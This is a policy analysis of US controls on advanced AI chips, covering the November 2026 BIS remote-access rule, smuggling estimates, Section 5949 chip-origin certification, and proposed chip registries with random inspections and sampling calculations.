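On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on "remote access" to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to the announcement, it is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by using data centres in third countries, but the announcement doesn't name those countries. Several law firms' summaries describe a new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies, whereas National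 Law Review mentions only the other five countries.

BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. BIS will review each application separately, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS.

The licence requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. An exporter using this exemption has to report each month on the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

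National Law Review's list of what these reports must contain doesn't include serial numbers. BIS would learn that a company in Malaysia had received 800 H200s, but not which 800, so an official couldn't use the report alone to tell a delivered chip from a substitute. The rule gives BIS more regular information about some deliveries, but it also abolishes the Data Center Validated End User programme, which contained BIS's only standing requirement for inventory logs.

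The rule's other main part deals with renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Some of those chips were probably diverted, but Chinese companies could also, apparently legally, rent time on chips that stayed in those countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the EAR.

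A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, exceed the limit, as do 334 B200s. The computing power of separate data centres is added together if a network links them into a single pool.

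To show that it didn't know of such use, the supplier has to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew. The *de minimis* rule doesn't exempt a company that puts covered American chips into a foreign-made server for this purpose.

The requirement can also apply long after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting too much capacity to a Chinese company, it needs a licence from BIS, even though no chip has moved or changed owner. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the obligations apply to whoever holds the hardware, including companies outside the United States. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get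 a licence.

BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. An October 2023 rule required a licence to send AI chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. BIS now interprets this as covering chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

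Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable", and both the older advice and BIS's own behaviour support that view. WilmerHale point out that BIS had pushed for a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law to exercise this power. A company that relied on the older advice would have a reasonable defence, but a court might still accept BIS's reading of the words.

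### How many chips have been diverted

Epoch AI reached its total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by adding up individual allegations. Others can therefore check it case by case, but the total may include some chips twice, because two reports may describe the same ones.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, instead estimated a range for a single year, 2024. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into China at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling.

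Even a single case is hard to convert into chips, because prosecutors and journalists often give a value in dollars. The men affiliated with Super Micro allegedly sent roughly $500 million worth of servers to China in spring 2025. If each eight-chip server cost $300,000 and held H100s, that would be about 1,700 servers and 13,000 chips. If each cost $400,000 and held B200s, there would be only 10,000 chips, but they would count as nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents by TPP. These prices are assumptions, but they show that a total in H100-equivalents depends heavily on what each missing server contained.

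The two published estimates therefore support the conclusion that diversion has probably been large enough to matter for China's AI companies. They can't show whether diversion rose or fell after a particular rule. They also exclude rented computing power, since the rented chips never entered China.

### Which records failed

If the allegations in the Super Micro indictment are true, all three kinds of record that BIS depends on failed: the papers named a false owner, that company passed the customer checks as a genuine buyer, and the dummy servers deceived the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald note that the accused include an executive and another senior employee, who would have known what a seller checks for.

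Different records failed in other cases:

| Case | Shipping papers | Customer checks | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers (alleged) | False about where the servers were | Accepted a company that was hiding the real destination | Deceived by replicas |
| TSMC dies in Huawei's processors (as reported) | Would have led only as far as the customer | Failed to connect Sophgo with Huawei | Came too late, as a laboratory teardown |
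| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Could be entirely accurate | Often didn't have to ask who rented the chips | Would find every chip in place |

Applied Materials doesn't fit the table because its main failure was a legal misjudgement. It knew where its machines were going and who would use them but wrongly concluded that it didn't need a licence, so better tracking would not have changed that decision.

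Other suspected cases are less well documented. According to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought many of Nvidia's AI processors, of diverting technology to China. This suspicion doesn't show whether any check failed, or which one.

Shipping papers are the weakest of the three against a determined smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on them as low in effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated corporate structures. BIS has the authority to compare licences with invoices, carrier tracking and warehouse receipts, but it is unclear how systematically it does so. Such comparisons would still catch a careless seller, or an American company selling directly to a prohibited customer.

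Avellar and Grunewald rate stronger customer checks as medium. These checks can uncover a hidden owner before a sale, but they can't show what the buyer does with the chips afterwards. A genuine company can resell its chips if its business fails or somebody offers a high enough price. The November rule is meant to address this by making suppliers collect the data centre's own checks, but a dishonest data centre could hand over a false list of customers.

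An inspector can compare the chips in a building with a list of serial numbers, which is not possible through paperwork or customer checks. The list must be accurate, and the inspector needs a way to tell whether the machine behind each sticker is real.

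## What a duty to declare the origin of chips requires

Nobody lists the serial numbers of the cheap chips inside printers, radios and power supplies. But when the federal purchasing ban in Section 5949 takes effect on 23 December 2027, companies that sell electronics to the US government will have to find out whether any of the banned companies made the chips inside their products.

### The February 2026 proposal

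The Federal Register's *Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) explains how the FAR Council, a group of federal agencies that writes the government's purchasing rules, would apply the ban. According to Mondaq's *(Don't) Let The Chips Fall Where They May*, Congress set a 23 December 2025 deadline for the final rule. The council published only a proposal, on 17 February 2026, and appears not to have issued a final rule by late November.

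Sellers therefore have about 13 months left and no final text to work from. They also had to wait for rules under Section 889, a ban on telecommunications equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies. According to NDIA (2024), an association of defence contractors, the council issued an interim rule a month before part of that ban took effect and still had no final rule nearly four years later.

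Besides the foundry SMIC, the proposal names CXMT, which makes computers' working memory, and YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage. The ban covers chips designed, produced or provided by any of these companies or their subsidiaries, affiliates or successors. The secretary of defence or of commerce can add other companies with ties to the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Until either secretary does so, agencies may buy products with chips from Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, or from TSMC's plant in China.

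The ban sets no minimum number or value of chips. A single SMIC diode worth a few cents would rule out a $50,000 machine. The ban also applies to off-the-shelf goods and to the smallest purchases.

The ban is stricter for "critical systems", which are mainly military and intelligence systems. An agency can't buy a product for such a system if that product uses another one containing a banned chip. The council gives the example of a ground station that has no banned chips itself but controls a drone that does. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* notes that the ban is still much narrower than Section 889, which in effect also makes contractors remove the banned equipment from their own offices.

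The proposal has several exemptions:

- Equipment that agencies already have before the ban starts, including spare parts for the rest of its life
- Commercial products and services with no alternative source, until 23 December 2028
- Chips from a company that the government adds to the ban after awarding the contract, unless it changes the contract to include them
- Commercial services other than information technology and telecommunications, such as hotel rooms
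- Electronic services incidental to a contract, such as the contractor's payroll

An agency head can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver wouldn't harm critical national security interests.

### What a seller has to ask and sign

Before making an offer, a seller must conduct a "reasonable inquiry", which the Federal Register defines as one intended to uncover information in the seller's possession, including anything it has acquired from outside. If the seller has no information about a product's chips, it must require its direct suppliers to conduct their own inquiry and certify the result. The seller doesn't need an independent audit, and it may rely in good faith on a supplier's certificate unless it finds a discrepancy or has reason to doubt the certificate.

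Suppose a company sells radios to the Coast Guard. It asks the firm that built the circuit board who made the chips. That firm asks its distributor, which asks the chip company. The chip company knows which foundry it used and certifies that it wasn't SMIC. Each firm then gives its customer a certificate, and the radio company signs the last one.

By submitting an offer, the seller certifies that it has made the inquiry and won't supply banned chips, except any that it discloses or that the government has waived. A seller that finds a banned chip must describe the product, identify the company that produced the chip and the sites where it was designed, fabricated, packaged and tested, and say whether an alternative exists. It must provide these details only "if known".

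A contractor that discovers or suspects a banned chip after winning the contract must report it within 72 hours, even if an exemption may apply. Congress had allowed up to 60 days for notices about critical systems, but the council chose the shorter period to match similar rules on security incidents. The contractor can't be held liable in a civil case on the basis of a timely report about a product that another company made. If it made the product itself, it gets the same protection only if it also shows a thorough and documented effort to find and remove the banned chips.

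The proposal would also require some contractors and subcontractors to tell non-federal customers, as well as federal ones, when a product contains a banned chip. The duty would apply to those that design chips using American technology and buy from SMIC, or from a company the government later adds to the ban. Mayer Brown expects in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Prohibit Acquisition of Semiconductors from China* (2026) that this could affect the wider market. Chip designers know which foundry they use, so the duty would fall on companies that have the information. But the FAR Council doesn't prescribe what they must disclose or how, and suggests a notice on a website might be enough.

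### What a certificate reveals

The radio company's certificate is only as reliable as the least reliable answer from its supply chain. If the board maker bought from a broker, or the distributor mixed stock from two foundries, perhaps nobody in the chain knows which foundry made the chips in the radio. The radio company could still sign honestly, because it had asked its supplier and had no reason to doubt the reply.

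A supplier might also refuse to sign, perhaps because federal buyers account for a tiny part of its sales. The proposal doesn't specify what a seller should do then. A cautious seller would change suppliers or disclose its suspicion, but a less cautious one could decide that it had made a reasonable inquiry and found nothing.

The number of disclosures doesn't show how well the system works, because a low count can mean either that banned chips are rare or that sellers failed to find them. As a hypothetical example, suppose agencies receive offers for 1,000 products, 300 of which contain a banned chip. If sellers find 20% of the banned chips, they disclose 60 products and wrongly certify the other 240. They also correctly certify the 700 clean products, so about 26% of the 940 certificates are false. If sellers find 80% of the banned chips, they disclose 240 products, and only about 8% of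 the 760 certificates are false.

To tell these cases apart, the government would have to test a sample of certified products. The council chose to rely on penalties, which it considers a sufficient deterrent for now. Penalties should deter a seller from lying, but they do little to stop a seller from unknowingly repeating a supplier's wrong answer.

The council considered requiring documents such as a hardware bill of materials, but decided against it because of the cost and because the electronics industry currently makes little use of such lists. It may add the requirement later. As a result, sellers have to name a factory only if they find a banned chip. A seller that certifies its product as clean doesn't have to say who made any of the chips, so an official has nothing specific to check.

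### Whether suppliers can answer

The council had earlier asked contractors whether they knew enough about their supply chains to tell if they used the banned companies' chips. NDIA answered "No". It said its members can easily identify their direct suppliers, but commercial customers don't normally ask where chips come from, so suppliers don't keep track. It added that a manufacturer that buys identical parts from several vendors and stores them together can't tell which part went into which product. NDIA didn't think software that maps supply chains from public information would solve this, because it considers the data outdated and inaccurate.

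NDIA has an interest in a lighter rule. But its answer fits the results of the Commerce Department's 2024 survey.

Chip companies have the information but worry about sharing it. In its original notice, the council considered a much broader duty to identify the companies and plants behind every chip in every product. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chipmakers, objected that suppliers treat this information as a trade secret. It argued that a customer that learned who had designed a chip could hire away the engineers and make its own version, and that a government database of the information would attract hackers.

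The association further argued that naming the companies would give the government no more assurance than a certificate, because both depend on what suppliers report. Suppliers can be wrong in either case, but if they name the foundry, an official can check that name against the foundry's records or have a laboratory open the chip. A certificate that a product contains no SMIC chips doesn't give the official a foundry name to check.

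The council dropped the broader duty and took up some of industry's other suggestions. Both associations had wanted agencies to tell sellers when a purchase was for a critical system, and the proposal requires this. The Semiconductor Industry Association had also suggested an online form that a supplier could complete once for all its customers and renew each year. The Commerce Department is now considering a website listing companies that have certified their products. The website would eliminate many duplicate questionnaires, but one mistaken certificate could mislead every customer that relied on it.

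Contractors still find the standard unclear. PSC (2026), an association of companies that sell services to the government, asked for a better definition of a reasonable inquiry and a more workable reporting deadline. It also doubts that American chip production is growing fast enough for the ban to start on time. The Box Commons' *Comment on FAR Semiconductor Prohibition (Case 2023-008)* (2026), from a little-known group, makes the opposite complaint, that the proposal has no independent check on where the chips in AI systems come from. The designer and foundry of the AI processors are usually well known, but it is harder to find out who made the small chips around them, such as those that regulate the server's power.

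### The government's cost estimate

The government expects the rule to cost about $1.86 billion over ten years, and businesses would pay nearly all of it. The first year would cost $530 million, and later years about $150 million each.

These figures depend on contractors and suppliers getting answers quickly. The government expects 45,900 contractors and 229,500 suppliers to make inquiries, but it has no data on the number of suppliers and assumed five per contractor. Its paperwork estimate allows 12 hours for a contractor to check all its products and four hours for a supplier to check one. A contractor that sells a single board with 60 different parts would have 12 minutes for each part number, and many contractors sell more than one product.

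The estimate also depends on how many companies find banned chips. The Federal Register puts this at 5% of the contractors and suppliers making inquiries, or 2,295 companies, but 2,295 is 5% of the contractors alone. Including the suppliers would give 13,770, six times as many. The government uses the smaller number to estimate what companies would spend on replacing products, so that part of the total may be far too low.

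The government assumes that each affected company will spend an average of $50,000 to replace a product it resells or uses, and $325,000 to redesign one it makes. The government had originally suggested $10,000 per product. The Semiconductor Industry Association called that figure low, because moving a chip to another foundry can require new masks (the stencils for printing its circuits) and new testing, which can cost $100,000 to $10 million. The association also estimated that finding and qualifying an alternative can take three to four years for some complex products. A company that started when the council published its proposal might therefore not finish before the end of the extra year allowed for products with no alternative.

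### Conflict minerals and metal content

A 2010 law already requires American companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. These companies also begin with a reasonable inquiry into the minerals' country of origin.

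The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that in 2014, the first year, about 30% of reporting companies could determine whether their minerals came from those countries. The share rose to about half in 2015 and then levelled off at a little over half. These figures are based on companies' own reports, so they don't show how many of the answers were right.

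Much of the improvement probably came from focusing on smelters, the plants that turn ore into metal. Metal from thousands of mines passes through a few hundred smelters, so auditors can check the smelters' purchases and publish a list of those that meet the standard. Manufacturers send their suppliers a common questionnaire asking which smelters they use. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited this practice of checking suppliers against a list as a better model than tracing every chip.

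Foundries resemble smelters as a bottleneck, but the comparison fails when a company has to answer for a particular product. A supplier often answers the minerals questionnaire for its whole business, listing every smelter whose metal might be in its products. If a chip supplier did the same, it would report that it uses SMIC for some parts and TSMC for others, and an agency couldn't tell from that whether it could buy a particular radio. A company may also report to the SEC that it couldn't determine the origin of its minerals and go on selling the product, whereas under Section 5949 a seller has to certify that its product contains no banned chips or disclose the problem.

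A laboratory can check a statement about which foundry made a chip long after the records have disappeared. This is one advantage chips have over minerals, because once a smelter has melted ore from several mines together, nobody can separate the sources.

The tariff rules introduced in 2025 for steel and aluminium were stricter. Importers of many finished products had to declare the value of the metal inside them and where the steel was first melted and poured, or where the aluminium was smelted and cast. If an importer didn't know the value of the metal, CBP charged the metal duty on the whole product. If the importer didn't know where the aluminium was smelted or cast, CBP applied the 200% rate meant for Russian metal.

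Such penalties give importers a strong reason to ask their suppliers where the chips were made, but also a reason to guess. Outsiders can count how many companies answered "unknown" in the minerals reports, but they can't do so for import declarations, which are confidential.

Metal is easier to document than chips because steel mills routinely issue a certificate for each batch, which a buyer can keep with the metal. A washing machine may also contain only a few types of steel, while its control board has dozens of different chips from many companies.

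### Standards for passing the information on

Section 5949 also requires the government to develop a way to trace chips from design to disposal. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked about the status of this work in 2024, and the 2026 proposal doesn't cover this requirement. Some existing standards could meet part of it, but none requires companies to declare a chip's foundry.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has drafted a framework for linking records held by different companies. Each company records what it did to a product, such as making, shipping or receiving it, and links this to the previous company's record. The link includes a hash, a short code calculated from the record's contents, which no longer matches if somebody alters the record. A buyer with permission can follow the links back, so nobody has to put all the data in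 one place. The framework is voluntary. It can show that a record has changed, but not that the first company entered the wrong foundry.

IPC-1782, an electronics industry standard, sets four levels of detail for the records that circuit board assembly factories keep about materials. The levels range from basic batch information to a record of which parts went into each board. A factory working at a high level could identify every board that received chips from a particular reel. Companies have to follow the standard only if they agree to it by contract, and a board maker can record which foundry made a chip only if its supplier provides that information.

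The European Union's digital product passport is a legal requirement, but not yet for chips. It is an electronic record that a buyer opens by scanning a code on the product. Under a 2024 regulation, the European Commission decides which product groups need one and what each record must contain. Its first work plan, from April 2025, includes steel, aluminium, textiles, furniture and tyres, but doesn't list chips as a product group. Large batteries need a passport from February 2027 under a separate law. These passports mainly serve environmental aims such as repair and recycling, so even a future passport for laptops might not name the foundries that made their chips.

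### What a usable declaration would contain

A declaration for Section 5949 could be fairly short. It wouldn't need the chip's customs origin, and it would need the place of packaging only if the government adds a packaging company to the ban. The Semiconductor Industry Association similarly suggested limiting any required information to wafer fabrication. But the ban also covers chips that the named companies designed or provided, so naming the foundry alone isn't enough.

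| Field | Who could fill it in | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Brand, part number and quantity of each chip | Board maker, from its bill of materials | An inspector who opens the product, if the markings are genuine and readable |
| Company that designed the chip | Chip company | Foundry, from its customer records |
| Foundry and plant for each die | Chip company | Foundry, from its production records, or a laboratory by teardown |
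| Lot code and production date | Board maker, from the reel's label | Chip company |
| Companies that sold the chip on | Each buyer, adding its own supplier | An auditor, by comparing invoices and delivery records |
| Basis for the answer (production record, supplier's certificate or unknown) | The company signing the declaration | An auditor, by asking for the evidence |

The foundry field has to name the maker of each die in a package. A processor made by TSMC might sit beside memory from CXMT, for example, and a declaration that named only TSMC would miss the banned memory.

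The lot code connects a general statement about a part to the chips in a particular product. If a chip company uses both SMIC and another foundry for the same part number, the board maker needs to know which lots went into its boards. It has to record which boards each reel was used for, but it doesn't need a separate record for each chip. Some factories mix reels without recording this and would have to change how they work.

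The foundry rule already gives foundries and packaging companies a legal reason to establish who designed an advanced chip, but no similar rule applies to ordinary microcontrollers.

Suppliers who don't know where a chip was made also have to be allowed to answer "unknown", at least at first. If that answer loses them every sale, many will sign whatever certificate their customer sends them. The government could accept "unknown" for ordinary office equipment until a fixed date, refuse it for critical systems, and use the answers to decide which parts to test.

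Chip companies could keep their foundries secret from customers by giving the details to an independent assessor, as the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed. The assessor would compare the declared lots with the foundry's records and tell the customer only whether a banned company was involved. The foundry would have to cooperate with this check, and SMIC has little reason to help American officials find its chips. For a suspicious part, the assessor would have to buy samples from the same lot and send them to a laboratory.

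## Registries of AI chips and the inspections that check them

An AI chip's owner and location can change many times, unlike its foundry, which a supplier needs to declare only once. An official who wants to find a particular chip therefore needs a record that its owners keep up to date. Since 2023 researchers have proposed a chip registry for this purpose, with random inspections to check the entries, but BIS hasn't set one up.

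### How to tell one AI chip from another

The serial number printed on a chip's package or board, or on the server around it, is the easiest identifier to read and also the easiest to fake. Anyone can move a label to another machine, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

Manufacturers can also write a number into the die itself, for example by permanently changing tiny fuses in the circuit. This number stays with the chip even if somebody relabels it or moves it to another server. To read the number electronically, an inspector has to power up the chip and query it through software. An owner who controls that software can make it return any number, including that of a real chip somewhere else.

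A secret key is much harder to imitate. The manufacturer stores the key inside the chip and keeps a matching public key. In an attestation, the inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the computer checks the signature with the public key. The number is new each time, so replaying an earlier answer fails.

Attestation proves that the real chip responded, but not that that chip is the one in front of the inspector. A dummy server in Malaysia could forward the inspector's random number over the internet to the real chip in China and pass back its response. An inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the chip from the network and testing it on a trusted machine.

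An owner might also extract the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem with remote attestation, because whoever has the key can imitate the chip from anywhere. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would see. Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the hardware should make tampering evident but doesn't have to prevent it.

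| Identifier | What a match proves | After relabelling | After removal from the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The label is the expected one | Lost or false | A number on the chip's package or board goes with it, but a chassis number stays behind |
| Number in the die | Something reported the chip's number | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Secret key | The real chip answered, unless someone has extracted its key | Unchanged | Unchanged |

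Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and using attestation as confirmation, since attestation takes more time.

### What a registry would record

The proposals differ in their details, but a registry would work roughly as follows for eight chips that end up in a Malaysian data centre:

1. After the final test, the packaging company enters each chip's identifier, with the designer as first owner.
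2. The designer reports selling the chips to a server builder. The server builder records which server they went into and reports its own sale to a reseller, which reports the sale to the data centre.
3. The data centre declares the building where it will use the server, and updates the entry if it moves the server.
4. If a chip fails, the data centre reports where it sent the chip for repair and which chip replaced it.
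5. When the data centre scraps the server, it reports the chips as destroyed and provides evidence.

Shavit would start tracking even earlier, at the wafer. Governments would monitor production at the few plants able to make such chips and then follow the wafers and dies through cutting and packaging. Otherwise, someone could divert dies before they were registered.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner of a chip responsible if it disappears. A reseller would then have a strong reason to report every sale, because it would remain responsible for any chip it sold without reporting.

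Scrapped chips need a separate check, because an owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that officials verify the disposal of old AI chips much as they do for chemical or nuclear materials.

### Who would run it and who would report

In March 2023, Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners to help governments verify compliance with rules on training large AI models. An international consortium of governments would run it, and data-centre operators would do most of the reporting. Individuals who buy a few chips could be exempt.

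In October 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald adapted the idea to export controls in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published by the Center for a New American Security. They proposed that BIS run a registry of exported chips, with owners required to report when they resold, lost or destroyed one. BIS could impose this duty through a licence that it would normally approve, as it already did for certain high-performance computers.

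Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or perhaps a few thousand. Their updated proposal, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), concluded that smuggling had probably grown enough to significantly undermine the controls. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that the proposal also recommended regular audits of distributors' sales data and contracts that forbid customers from reselling chips.

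Other papers kept to an international registry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers, with help from cloud companies. It argues that advanced chips are so hard to make that nobody could easily build a secret factory for unregistered ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes adding each chip's declared use to the record and having certified outside auditors check it.

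A registry might also help against distributed training, in which a developer spreads the work over many small sites to avoid attention. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that this method is less efficient and therefore needs more chips. A developer who hid the sites would still have to explain the chips or obtain many unregistered ones.

In their 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald return to a registry run by BIS. They want it to include sales from one foreign country to another, but admit that some governments and resellers may not cooperate.

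### How inspectors would check the entries

Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways to check where chips are, based on their own judgement rather than test results. "High" effectiveness means that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find the check difficult to evade.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
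| Site visits | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

An auditor traces documents by comparing the licences for a random sample of chips with their shipping and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald would apply this method mainly to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries.

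Before a site visit, the data centre sends the inspectors its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. The inspectors check the staff's credentials, count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the records. They also look for signs that labels have been moved and test whether the equipment works, which would expose dummy servers like those described in the Super Micro indictment. Even without a list of serial numbers, a visit can show that a building is too small to hold, for example, 10,000 chips.

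Fixed cameras can watch the racks between visits. Each camera would have its own cryptographic identity and be in view of another camera, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on the other. Another method is a video walkthrough, in which an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. AI-generated video is the main threat to both methods. Cameras also can't show what happens in undeclared buildings. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors relied too heavily on visits to declared facilities in Iraq and missed its secret weapons programme.

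In a return request, BIS would pick a chip at random from the registry and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chip's identity, look for tampering and send it back. If the chip arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where they consider the risk of diversion high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

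The "high" rating for return requests seems generous. The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country, but a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. A smuggler who received a few requests a year could have a courier carry each chip to Singapore and post it from there. Requiring owners to use a company such as FedEx or DHL would reveal a parcel posted in China, but not a chip that a courier brought in by hand. Smuggling a chip back out of China for each request would still cost money and risk discovery.

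### Whether data centres could spare the chips

Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would cause little disruption because data centres already remove chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year, or nine in every 2,000. Fist and Grunewald had proposed inspecting one chip in every 2,000 each year. At that rate, return requests would increase removals by about 11%.

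This margin is much weaker than Fist and Grunewald expected in 2023. They estimated from older hardware that about 5% of AI chips would fail each year, or 100 in every 2,000. The newer rate is also uncertain, because 0.45% of 1,056 chips is fewer than five failures a year. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, report that the H100s on the same system were still in early deployment, with a median utilisation of 20%. Chips in a busy commercial data centre might fail more often, which would strengthen the argument.

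Removing one chip can mean removing others. Nvidia's GB200, for instance, puts two AI chips and an ordinary processor on the same board. BIS could lend owners replacements from a reserve stock, as both papers suggest, but it would need to stock the right boards for each kind of server.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share *f* of the registered chips is missing. A randomly chosen chip is then present with probability 1 − *f*, and all the chips in a sample of *n* are present with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

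1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Inspectors who sample 300 chips have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing if 1% are missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 0.1% are missing, the chance is 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26).

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 inspections are as informative for 3 million chips as for 100,000. But governments care about how many chips are missing, and 0.1% of 10 million chips is 10,000, enough for a large AI cluster. A sample of 300 would probably miss a diversion of that size.

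Fist and Grunewald rearrange the formula to find the sample needed to detect a fixed number of missing chips. If *S* is the total number of chips, *N* the number missing and *p* the desired chance of detection, the sample is:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

BIS would need to inspect 229 chips to have a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips among 1 million. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. If the same number were missing among 10 million chips, each six-month sample would rise to about 2,300.

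The formula assumes that every chip is equally likely to be picked and that its owner can't predict the choice. It also assumes that the sample is small compared with the total. If inspectors check 300 chips out of 1,000 and ten are missing, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 97%, slightly higher than the formula gives.

Inspectors must choose chips from the whole registry, because checking 300 chips in one data centre gives a result for that building only. But 300 chips chosen from the whole registry could be in dozens of buildings, so Fist and Grunewald prefer to have owners send the chips in by post.

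The most doubtful assumption is that an inspector will recognise every missing chip. If smugglers replace the missing chips with dummies that fool inspectors half the time, the chance of discovering that 1% are missing falls from 95% to 78%. If the dummies always fool inspectors, even checking every chip would not reveal the loss.

Honest mistakes can also look like smuggling. If owners forgot to update 1% of the entries after repairs or moves, a sample of 300 would contain about three discrepancies even if nobody had smuggled anything. BIS would have to investigate each one before accusing the owner.

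Given the scale of past smuggling, even a small inspection programme might be useful. Roughly 140,000 chips are thought to have been smuggled into China in 2024. If they had all come from a registry of 5 million, inspecting a random sample of 106 would have had a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip, assuming that inspectors could recognise a dummy left in its place.

Verifying how owners use their chips would take far more inspections. In Shavit's plan, chips occasionally save a trace of the model they are training, and inspectors look for traces of forbidden training runs. Inspectors would need roughly 232,000 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips within 30 days of its end. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

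### Whether BIS could do the work

Fist and Grunewald estimated that inspecting chips by post would cost BIS about $11 million a year. Most of that would pay for 33 staff, including one in each of 30 offices abroad. BIS could start with a pilot for less than $1 million by using some of its existing inspection capacity.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has little capacity to check exports after delivery and doesn't manage it well. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 such checks on about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, or one for every 14,600 exports. Both figures cover all kinds of goods, so they don't show how often BIS checked AI chips. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's system and that nobody had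 carried out 23 of them.

Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. BIS's software couldn't alert supervisors to overdue checks, and managers learned of the problem only from the audit. A programme with 48-hour deadlines would depend on staff noticing a late chip within days. BIS has accepted the auditors' recommendations for closer supervision.

Private auditors could take over much of the inspection work. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. The auditors could be accounting firms, inspection companies or new specialists. They would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise one that didn't follow it.

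Aarne and Grunewald calculate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any particular chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This is a stricter goal than detecting large-scale smuggling. They estimate the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. That seems low for a visit that may require travelling abroad, counting thousands of chips and testing some of them, though they call their estimate an upper bound.

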